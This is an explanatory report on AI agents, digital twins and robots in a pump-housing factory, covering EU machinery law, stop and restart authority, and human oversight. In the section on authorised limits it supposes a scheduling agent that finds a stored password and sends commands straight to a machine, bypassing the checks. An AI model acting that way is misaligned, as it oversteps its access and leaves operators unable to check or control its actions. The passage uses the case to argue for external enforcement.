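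The test was easier than real use in two ways. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so mismatches between the two could not cause errors in its predictions. The simulated clock also stopped while the agent worked out its answer, whereas a real tank would have kept leaking during that time.

In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, Xia (2026) used LLM agents to control real equipment. A manager agent broke a request into steps, operator agents turned the steps into commands, and a digital twin passed the commands to the machines and reported what happened. The twin served mainly as an interface, and Xia studied simulation separately. In 50 test cases, 88% of the plans ran without errors and did what the user had asked.

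In a later version that reacted to events as they occurred, GPT-4o chose the correct command in 81% of 100 test cases. Training on examples raised the larger models to between 95% and 100%. Newer models would probably do better. But even at 95%, a run of ten commands is entirely correct only about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, so each command is worth checking before it reaches a machine. Xia concludes that people still need to oversee the planning system.

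### Resequencing the pump housings

Here is how the design could handle the breakdown of machine A. At 10:40, an order due at 14:00 is still 25 housings short. Machine B is free from 11:00 and machine C from 13:00.

1. **The agent proposes.** It suggests making 20 housings on B and 5 on C. By the planned times, B would finish at 13:45 and C at about 13:18.
2. **Fixed rules check the proposal.** They confirm that both machines are approved for this housing, that the quantities add up to 25, and that the plan postpones no maintenance and changes no speeds. Engineers wrote these rules beforehand.
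3. **The twin tests it.** B has a worn tool and has needed 7 minutes per housing this week instead of 6. The twin uses the measured time, finds that B would finish at 14:05, and rejects the plan.
4. **The agent revises it.** It now suggests 15 housings on B and 10 on C. They would finish at 13:30 and 13:35, and the new plan passes both checks.
5. **A person approves.** The operator sees the plan, its effect on other orders and the version that the twin rejected. He can accept, change or refuse it. If any order were going to be late, the line leader would decide instead. If nobody answers by 10:55, the agent changes nothing and the line leader gets a call.
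6. **The production control system executes.** It checks that B and C are still available, then sends each machine a program number and a quantity from its list of permitted commands. The safety controller can stop either machine at any time.
7. **The agent monitors progress.** If B falls behind, the agent makes a new proposal, which goes through the same steps.

There is time for a person to approve because B isn't free until 11:00.

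The twin's predictions are only as reliable as its data. Without data on B's worn tool, the first plan would have passed the simulation, and the order would have been five minutes late. Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment couldn't reveal this kind of failure. Careful operators would also run the simulation many times with ordinary delays added, because a plan that finishes at 13:35 when everything goes well might miss the deadline one day in ten.

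The operator's approval of the split covers only that morning's plan. If the agent then proposes splitting orders whenever a machine fails, that would change the protocol, and the line leader should decide on it separately after seeing how a few splits have turned out. She should also review the plans together from time to time, because each might pass every check even if, over a month, all the rush jobs went to the same night-shift operator.

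### Staying within authorised limits

All of this assumes that the agent submits its plans for checking. Management gives up checking every step in exchange for limits on what the agent may do, so delegation depends on the agent staying within those limits. If the scheduling agent finds a stored password and sends commands straight to machine B, the twin and the operator can check only the plans it submitted.

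Systems outside the agent should therefore enforce its limits. The plant can give the agent read-only access to machine data, withhold passwords from it and have the production control system reject any command without a recorded approval. Instructing the agent to stay within its scope is useful, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep a person in the loop for important decisions and to have a way to continue safely if the AI fails. They hold people responsible for functional safety and say that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety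 decisions. The guidance has no legal force, and a pump factory may not count as critical infrastructure, but the factory's machines have similar controllers.

Resequencing orders is not normally a safety decision, so the guidance allows the scheduling agent to do it. But the agent could put a worker at risk by sending a batch of 40-kilogram castings to a cell where one person works alone without a hoist. Step 2 should therefore include a rule about weights and staffing, written by someone who knows the cells.

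Decisions that can't injure anyone may also need a person's approval. National Law Review's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* describes a hypothetical car-parts supplier whose forecasting agent gets demand wrong and cuts steel orders. The company then faces a dispute over minimum volumes, pays for express freight to cover the shortage and may owe its customer a penalty. The article recommends three tiers of control: AI that advises, AI whose recommendations a person approves, and AI that acts alone under continuous monitoring with an emergency shutdown. The pump plant's agent could propose schedules for a person to approve and only advise on purchases of castings.

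### Robots that follow instructions

AI can also choose a robot's movements. An ordinary cobot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the casting in the fixture", and outputs the movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, represents each component of a movement as one of 256 numbers, which it outputs much as a language model outputs words. The arm moves a little, the camera takes another picture, and the model predicts the next movement.

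A robot controlled by an AI model can handle a casting lying at an odd angle, even if nobody programmed a path for that case. Because the path isn't programmed, nobody can tell in advance where the arm will go, so the safety controller has to limit the arm's speed and reach regardless of what the model outputs.

Lack of precision is a problem in machining. Zhang cites a 2025 benchmark of π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. After training for industrial tasks, π0 succeeded in about 60% of simple grasps, and its errors in high-precision placing reached 2.2 centimetres and 12.4 degrees. At that rate, it would fail to pick up 16 of 40 castings at the first attempt. If each attempt were independent, two or three would still not be picked up after three. A failed grasp wastes only seconds, but a casting two centimetres out of place in a machine tool could break the cutter.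 The figures are more than a year old and the field is moving fast, so current models may be considerably better. Based on the 2025 results, the plant should keep using its ordinary cobot for loading and try the new kind of robot on a task such as sorting mixed castings from a bin.

Humanoid robots attract attention because they could, in principle, work in places built for people. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported on a trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. If the company's figures are right, a humanoid can do one repetitive job for months. The figures aren't evidence that it does the job better or more cheaply than a conventional robot arm, or that it could switch quickly to a different job.

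Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese company Unitree, a leading robot manufacturer, acknowledged at a trade fair in October 2026 that large-scale industrial use of robots still faces difficulties with generalisation and efficiency, according to City News Service's *AI and IC Innovations Take Center Stage at China's Premier Industrial Show* (2026). He expects the industry to solve them within a few years. Because he sells robots, his forecast is weaker evidence than his acknowledgement of the difficulties.

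### How far deployment has got

The best survey of AI agents in industry is by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*. They screened 2,341 publications, kept 88 that described a concrete application, and rated each on the nine-point scale of technology readiness levels:

| Level | Stage | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 (15.9%) |
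| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | Prototype of the full system to operational use | 8 (9.1%) |

Zhang cites these figures as evidence that the technology is more than a laboratory curiosity but not yet ready for industrial deployment. The figures don't measure how many factories use agents. Only 19 of the 88 publications concern production and manufacturing control, while the rest cover power grids, product design, logistics and other areas. Henkel and colleagues ran their search in September 2025, and companies seldom publish papers about software they use every day, so actual use in late 2026 could be well above what the survey suggests.

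Henkel and colleagues found that helping users made up 30.9% of the purposes they recorded for AI agents, compared with 6.5% for planning and 4.8% for scheduling. In an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents, planning made up 35.6% and scheduling 15.3%. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable LLM output may explain the drop in planning. Only 3 of the 88 publications showed agents negotiating. So in 2025, AI agents were mostly answering questions and monitoring equipment, while older software did more of the coordinating that Zhang expects them to take over. Zhang concedes that the evidence shows the technology is the right type for this work, but not that it has replaced the people who do it.

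The two systems described above are at an early stage too. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) proposes five levels of readiness for a related kind of manufacturing AI: simulation only, validation in a digital twin, a physical pilot, production use and certified safety-critical operation. Vyas and Mercangöz's system would be at the first level and Xia's at the third.

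Managers are also hesitant. National Law Review cites a 2026 PwC survey in which 37% of operations leaders were comfortable with AI agents carrying out whole processes.

At the end of 2025, China's government launched a drive to bring AI into manufacturing, according to *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. Zhang writes that the plan is to have 1,000 industrial agents, three to five general-purpose industrial models, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 demonstration scenarios by 2027.

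Whether China meets the target will depend heavily on what counts as an agent. Global Times' *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* (2026) reports that the province of Anhui published a list of 26 featured industrial agents in September 2026. At the same event, the carmaker Chery said that its employees had created more than 5,000 "digital employees", which together complete over 14,000 tasks a day. That is about three tasks each, so many are probably small office tools. By Chery's way of counting, one company already has about five times as many agents as the national target requires. An expert from the China Society of Industrial Economics told the newspaper that AI was still better at "talking" than "doing".

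Work on common standards is further along. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, July 2026) reported seven national standards for connecting AI agents, including standards for identity, descriptions of what an agent can do and tool use. Organisers gave out more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. The codes let a factory trace which agent sent a command, which will help after an accident, but they don't measure how often an agent is wrong.

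An industry conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a ministry official said at the conference that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers now use AI. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including vision models like the pump plant's. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state. Before buying an agent, the pump plant's management would want a reliability test to measure how often the agent's plans fail in a plant that differs from its digital twin, and how often the agent attempts actions it isn't permitted to take.

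## Safety functions and the power to stop a machine

A safety function, meaning a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, determines whether the cobot stops when someone reaches into its path. The scheduling agent has no part in that decision, whether or not it passes its reliability test. If it fails the test, it can make an order late. Plants usually run safety functions on a separate controller that does very little else. In the pump plant, this controller monitors a laser scanner, a gate switch and the emergency-stop buttons. If any of them gives a signal, the controller halts the cobot, regardless of commands from the production software.

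The controller is deliberately simple. An engineer can check every combination of its few inputs to confirm that each dangerous one leads to a stop, which nobody can do for an AI agent. An independent body can then certify the controller separately, and the certificate stays valid when the plant replaces its scheduling software.

### Anyone may stop, few may restart

The plant lets the safety controller and every person nearby stop the robot without the others' agreement, whereas it can give most other decisions to whichever party decides best. This makes sense because an unnecessary stop costs so little. If the line needs four minutes to restart, the plant loses four housings, or €20 in profit. If a crushed hand costs €500,000 (counting only what can be measured in money), stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an injury exceeds 1 in 25,000. Even an apprentice on his first day can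 therefore be right to press the button when nearly all his stops turn out to be unnecessary.

A wrong restart, on the other hand, can crush the hand. Suppose the controller and the operator each overlook a person in the danger zone 10% of the time, independently of each other. If either can stop the robot, it keeps moving only when both overlook the person, which is 1% of the time. If either could also restart it, it would start with someone inside 19% of the time. Requiring both to agree brings this back down to 1%. (The real figure would be higher if both have trouble seeing behind the machine tool.)

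The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains the same asymmetry. Stop controls must take priority over start controls. On a machine with several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop buttons. A person must deliberately operate a control to start the machine or to restart it after any stoppage. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not trigger one. Whoever starts the machine must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to leave the danger zone or prevent the start.

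As an exception, machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. This matters a good deal for cobots. If a cobot pauses whenever the operator walks past, he might otherwise have to press "restart" a hundred times a shift, and he would soon press it without looking. Letting the cobot resume once he has left is probably safer, provided the scanner covers every place where a person could stand.

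An occasional unnecessary stop has little effect on production, but ten a shift would lose the pump plant 40 minutes and tempt somebody to tape over the scanner. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to be hard to bypass, and people also have much less reason to try when false alarms are rare.

### Deaths during maintenance

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, reports that 34 of these deaths involved stationary robots, 32 involved a robot striking a worker, and 24 (59%) happened during robot maintenance.

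Carr concludes that traditional robots have a good safety record. Fewer than two deaths a year is a small number, but a keyword search can miss cases, and deaths are only part of the harm. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

Maintenance accounts for a large share of the deaths, even though people spend much less time repairing robots than working near them. Layne's counts don't include hours, but if maintenance took up 5% of the time people spent near robots, an hour of it would have been about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work near them.

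A technician is exposed because she has to work where the guards normally keep people out, and she may also need the robot powered, for example to test a joint. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, most of the deaths involved self-powered robots undergoing maintenance. This suggests that cutting off the power would have prevented many of them. But the counts don't separate robots that somebody restarted from those that nobody had switched off, so they are only indirect evidence about restarting.

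A machine can restart when no one intends it to. Suppose the technician clears a jam and her sleeve passes in front of the sensor that detects castings. The control program registers a casting and begins the next cycle. For work with a guard open, the Machinery Regulation therefore requires a mode in which triggering a sensor cannot start anything dangerous. In this mode, the robot may move only while a person holds down a control, and only in reduced-risk conditions.

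Experience alone doesn't protect people. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a fatal accident in 1984 in which an industrial robot trapped a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

The usual protection when a repair doesn't need power is a lockout. The technician switches off the energy supply, puts her own padlock on the switch and keeps the key. If three people work inside, each adds a padlock, so any of them, including the most junior, can prevent a restart. The plant manager can't overrule them from the office. The padlocks also keep the machine off if an AI agent sends it a new job while they are inside.

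### Jidoka at Toyota

Toyota has long divided the right to stop work in a similar way to protect quality. Its principle of jidoka, often translated as "automation with a human touch", goes back to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company. The looms stopped by themselves when a thread broke, which prevented faulty cloth and let one weaver look after many looms.

On a car assembly line, workers can stop the line, just as the machines can. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. This short delay is reasonable for a loose bolt, but it would be too long if a person's arm were in a robot's path.

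*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts today's interest in keeping a human in the loop with a view from the jidoka tradition that having a person supervise an automatic machine is a sign of poor maintenance and poor work organisation. The two ideas conflict less than they seem to. Having someone watch for broken threads is a waste if the loom can detect them, but a person can still notice problems that the loom has no sensor for.

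In the pump plant, the vision model could stop the boring machine after three bad housings in a row, and the operator could stop it because it sounded wrong. This would give him more authority than the emergency stop does, because he wouldn't need to claim that anyone was in danger. His real authority would depend on how the line leader responded. He would stop the machine again if she thanked him for a false alarm, but probably not if she asked who was going to pay for the lost housings. A month without stops is more likely to mean that workers are afraid to stop the line than that nothing went wrong.

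### Limiting force and keeping a distance

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision has two parts, one on the robot itself and one on robot applications and cells, as The Robot Report describes. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 now defines two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. The revision also incorporates most of the formerly separate specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. Some changes only make the rules explicit. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports that an ordinary stop, and not only the emergency stop, must now be a safety function.

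An expert interviewed in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that most of the major improvements are in Part 2, which treats the robot application separately from the cell. An application includes the gripper, the part and the intended use. The distinction matters because a robot that is safe with a foam block can be dangerous with a rough casting.

One way to protect people near a cobot is to limit the force and pressure of any contact so that it doesn't injure them. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes between clamping a body part and merely pushing it aside. Force limits matter most for broad contact and pressure limits for sharp edges. ISO/TS 15066 set a limit of 140 newtons for a clamped hand, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and twice that for a brief push. Spread over 20 square centimetres of padding, 140 newtons produces a pressure of 7 newtons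 per square centimetre. On a casting's edge with a contact area of half a square centimetre, the same force produces 40 times the pressure.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot moved sharp tools against soft material such as lamb tissue. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deeply. A light arm alone therefore does not make a robot safe, and the pump plant's cobot may need a cover over the casting's edges.

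The other way is to stop the robot before it reaches the person. The safety controller measures the distance between them and triggers a stop if it falls below a minimum:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's.
- t_r is the time the system takes to react, and t_s the time the robot then takes to stop.
- d_s is the distance the robot covers while stopping.
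- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The person is assumed to keep moving towards the robot until it has stopped. In this example, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1.0 metres per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.26 metres. In the second column, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds longer, as it might be if an AI model had to recognise people in camera images.

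| | Fast sensor | Slower AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.15 m | 1.67 m |

The extra 0.2 seconds adds 0.52 metres to the required separation, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. The circular area that must stay clear around the robot more than doubles, from about 4.2 to 8.8 square metres. If the plant lacked the space, it could keep the separation at 1.15 metres by slowing the robot to about 0.48 metres per second, assuming the brakes slow it at the same rate.

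A laser scanner stops the robot for both people and pallets because it can't tell them apart. An AI model that could would cause fewer stops, and the plant might still gain more output from that than it lost through the slower speed. But the model would then have the power to keep the robot moving, so the plant would need strong evidence that the model never mistakes a person for a pallet.

### Why learned models are hard to certify

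IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. At the second of its four levels, which is common for industrial robots, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once per million hours. For hardware, engineers can add up the known failure rates of the components. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard relies on careful development instead. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review and test the result.

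A model that has learned to recognise people from photographs doesn't fit this method well, because nobody can write a complete description of what a person looks like, and no line of code corresponds to someone crouching behind a crate. Its mistakes also tend to repeat, unlike the random failures of a relay. If it misses a crouching person in one image, it will probably miss him in the next, because the two images are nearly identical. Suppose the model misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 images, and the camera takes 30 images a second. Five misses in a row would occur about once in nine billion hours if the misses were independent, but because they aren't, such runs could be many orders of magnitude more frequent.

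Testing can't easily show that dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a plant would need to run it for about three million hours, or some 340 years, without one. A hundred test cells could do that in three and a half years, but the result would hold only for the conditions in those cells, and testing would have to start again if the model were retrained.

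In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. They can't fully cover the second, but engineers can find other ways to show that it is safe enough. Nobody knows of a sufficient way to do this for the third. The report also considers how the AI is used, since a model that makes safety decisions needs far more scrutiny than one used only in development. TR 5469 only gives guidance, but the follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

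A plant can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the AI model add stops but never cancel them. The certified scanner would guarantee the minimum distance, and the model could slow the cobot earlier, for instance when it predicts that the operator is about to turn round. If the model failed, the scanner would still stop the cobot. The operator could still get used to the early slowing and start to walk dangerously close. The main drawback is that the model couldn't prevent the unnecessary stops for pallets, and preventing them may be why the plant wanted the model.

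### What EU law requires from 2027

Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can't certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" on their own. A notified body (an independent organisation that a government has approved for the purpose) must examine the design, the individual unit or the manufacturer's whole quality system. The manufacturer of an ordinary scanner that detects people may still assess it internally if it follows the official standards. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes self-evolving safety components as one of six categories with a higher risk.

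The Regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and someone must be able to correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The cobot could therefore learn a better grip for odd-shaped castings, but if it learned that the operator usually steps back in time, it couldn't shorten the separation distance in response.

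The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear which systems count. Most factory models learn from data before delivery and then stay fixed. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and would gain from a broad reading, argues that these models count because the training itself was a form of evolution, and concludes that most machine-learning components will probably have to comply. The Regulation gives some support to a narrower reading, as it requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which suggests changes after delivery. But one of its reasons for putting a category on the stricter list is uncertainty about how to assess the risk, and that applies to fixed models too. A cautious manufacturer would go to a notified body in either case.

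Under the original AI Act, an AI safety component in a machine could have fallen under both that act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on human oversight, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

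According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The German occupational-safety body KAN reports in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. For up to 18 months between January 2027 and the Commission's deadline, the rules on self-evolving components may apply without the more detailed AI requirements. During that time, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

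The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that a plant uses only for efficiency, convenience or quality control doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger people. The pump plant's scheduling agent and vision model normally wouldn't meet the definition, but a model that detects people near the cobot would.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

All these rules work best for machines that become harmless when they stop. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out that a humanoid robot balances by constantly making small corrections, so it collapses without power. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing almost that far away as it falls. An emergency stop that protects the operator from the robot's hands could therefore make the robot fall on him.

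A legged robot could kneel or sit down before the power goes off. But then its motors, sensors and balancing software would all have to keep working for another second or two, and they would become part of the safety function. Certifying them would be much harder than certifying a switch that cuts the power.

Existing standards don't cover factory robots that both move around and balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't address factories. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarises the work of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, which spent 18 months on the problem and called for new tests of stability and falling.

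The main project is ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO lists it as a committee draft, which experts are still reviewing. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. Until about mid-2028, a plant that wants humanoids will therefore have to rely largely on its own risk assessment. The simplest precaution is to keep people out of the area where a robot could fall.

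### Who has the last word

One simple rule for final authority is that a person can always overrule the machine. Another is that the safety system can always overrule the person. Each rule has failed in a well-known accident outside manufacturing.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically within a few minutes. But a light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, and another instrument that the system held too much water. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the cooling on.

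The operators had full authority and used it to remove the protection that was working. This is a strong case against letting one person switch off a safety function on his own judgement, especially when his instruments may be wrong. It is a weaker case for excluding people, because the leak went on for more than two hours until a newly arrived supervisor had a second valve closed, which no automatic system had done. After the accident, the US regulator told similar plants to let operators turn off the emergency cooling only when they had evidence that set conditions were met, such as the water being well below its boiling point.

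The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the opposite danger. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

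Formally, the pilots could overrule MCAS. They could counter each movement with a switch on the control column, and the Lion Air captain did so more than 20 times, but MCAS started again a few seconds later. They could also cut the power to the motor it used. The Ethiopian crew did this, then found that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at that speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know it existed.

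The pilots had formal authority over MCAS but too little knowledge, time or strength to exercise it, so the accidents aren't a pure test of giving automation final authority. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too high, and limits it so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column.

Whether a person or a machine can act alone should depend on whether the action adds protection or removes it, and neither should have final authority over everything. Where everyone knows which state is safe, any party should be able to put the system into that state alone, but leaving it should require evidence and a second party's agreement. This rule would have kept the cooling on at Three Mile Island. It would not have been enough on the 737 MAX, because an aircraft in flight has no safe state as simple as "stopped". Pushing the nose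 down protects the passengers if the aircraft is about to stall, but can kill them if a faulty sensor triggers it. In such cases, the automation needs independent sensors and limited authority, and people need an override that they have practised using.

Most of the pump plant's machines are safe when they stand still, so the safety controller and everyone nearby can have the power to stop them, but the plant still has to look for exceptions. If the cobot has clamped the operator's hand against a fixture, a stop with the brakes on keeps the hand trapped. If it holds a casting with an electromagnet, cutting the power drops the casting on his foot. The plant should use a gripper that stays closed without power and fit a release that lets a colleague push the arm away by hand, and the operators should practise using the release.

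## Human oversight and responsibility

Anyone near the cobot can press the emergency stop without knowing how the cobot works. Supervising software that recommends machine settings or sequences of orders takes more than a button. Human oversight means supervision by a person who can understand a system's behaviour, intervene and stop it. A supervisor can do this only under five conditions:

- Information: she can see what the system is doing or proposing, and which data it used.
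- Understanding: she knows what the system is meant to do and where it tends to go wrong.
- Time: she can look into a decision before it takes effect, or before its effects become hard to reverse.
- Skill: she knows the work well enough to recognise a bad result and take over.
- Power to act: the controls let her refuse or reverse a decision, and nobody punishes her for doing so.

One missing condition can make the other four useless. The Lion Air pilots had the power to stop MCAS but no information about it.

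### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system waits for her approval before each action. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and may intervene. She is out of the loop if it acts with nobody watching, or too fast for anyone to intervene. In the pump plant, the operator is in the loop when he approves a plan to split an order between two machines. The line leader is on the loop when the scheduling agent changes the queue and sends her a message. Everyone is out of the loop when the controller shifts a worn boring tool by a few hundredths of a millimetre.

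Having a person in the loop differs in practice from having one on the loop mainly when nobody responds. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval, so an order may be late, whereas with a person on the loop it goes ahead even if the action is wrong. A plant should therefore require approval where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay, and rely on intervention where a delay would do more harm.

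These labels describe a procedure, and the five conditions show whether it works. An operator who has to approve every setting but has only ten seconds for each is formally in the loop but has no real authority. A line leader who is only on the loop may have more influence than this operator if she gets clear alarms and has ten minutes to reverse a change.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why supervisors so often lack skill and understanding. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

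1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. The process is then behaving unusually, so the operator needs more skill than on an average day.
3. People keep that skill, and a picture of the current state of the process, by controlling the process themselves.
4. Automation takes that control away from them.

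Therefore, the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is when he has to take over.

Bainbridge gives most of her evidence for the third premise. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether he or the plant is at fault. He also lacks a sense of what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but an operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have that time.

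Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge adds that if a plant automates a decision because the software judges better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking it, which she calls "an impossible task".

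"Impossible" is too strong for decisions that are easier to check than to make. The operator may be unable to find the best sequence for 30 orders but can see that a proposed one makes the hospital's order late. It fits better when nobody can tell a good decision from a bad one until its effects appear, as with a cutting speed that wears out a tool over a week. The argument also matters less where a plant can easily stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, as it is for most of the pump plant's machines.

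Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is impractical. She also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. For example, if the boring tool's controller corrects for more wear each hour, it should also report that the corrections are growing.

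Written procedures are a weaker remedy because they can't cover every case. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". *The ironies of human factors* extends this point to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all three to reduce variation in how people work, yet few of these measures would succeed if people didn't vary their work to fill the gaps.

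According to Bainbridge, operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. Spending on that training is hard to justify if the operator has not had to intervene in three years.

### When the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this trade-off by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean performance always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

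Performance was higher with more automation while the system worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but lower with more automation when the system broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments, five of which found a decline). People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), though the results were inconsistent across experiments.

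The damage seemed greatest once the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured such performance, so the figure is a reason to investigate the boundary but does not prove that it exists. In the pump plant, software that reports an overheating bearing is analysing information, while software that tells the operator to cut the speed by 20% is choosing an action.

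Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these experiments in a reply to another researcher, doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex plant. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce beforehand. That is a good reason to distrust the exact sizes of the correlations, but their direction is more believable because it agrees with what Bainbridge had observed about skills in real process plants. Managers can also test this in their own factory by switching off the software during a quiet shift and timing how long the operators take to recover.

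### AI advice in a simulated control room

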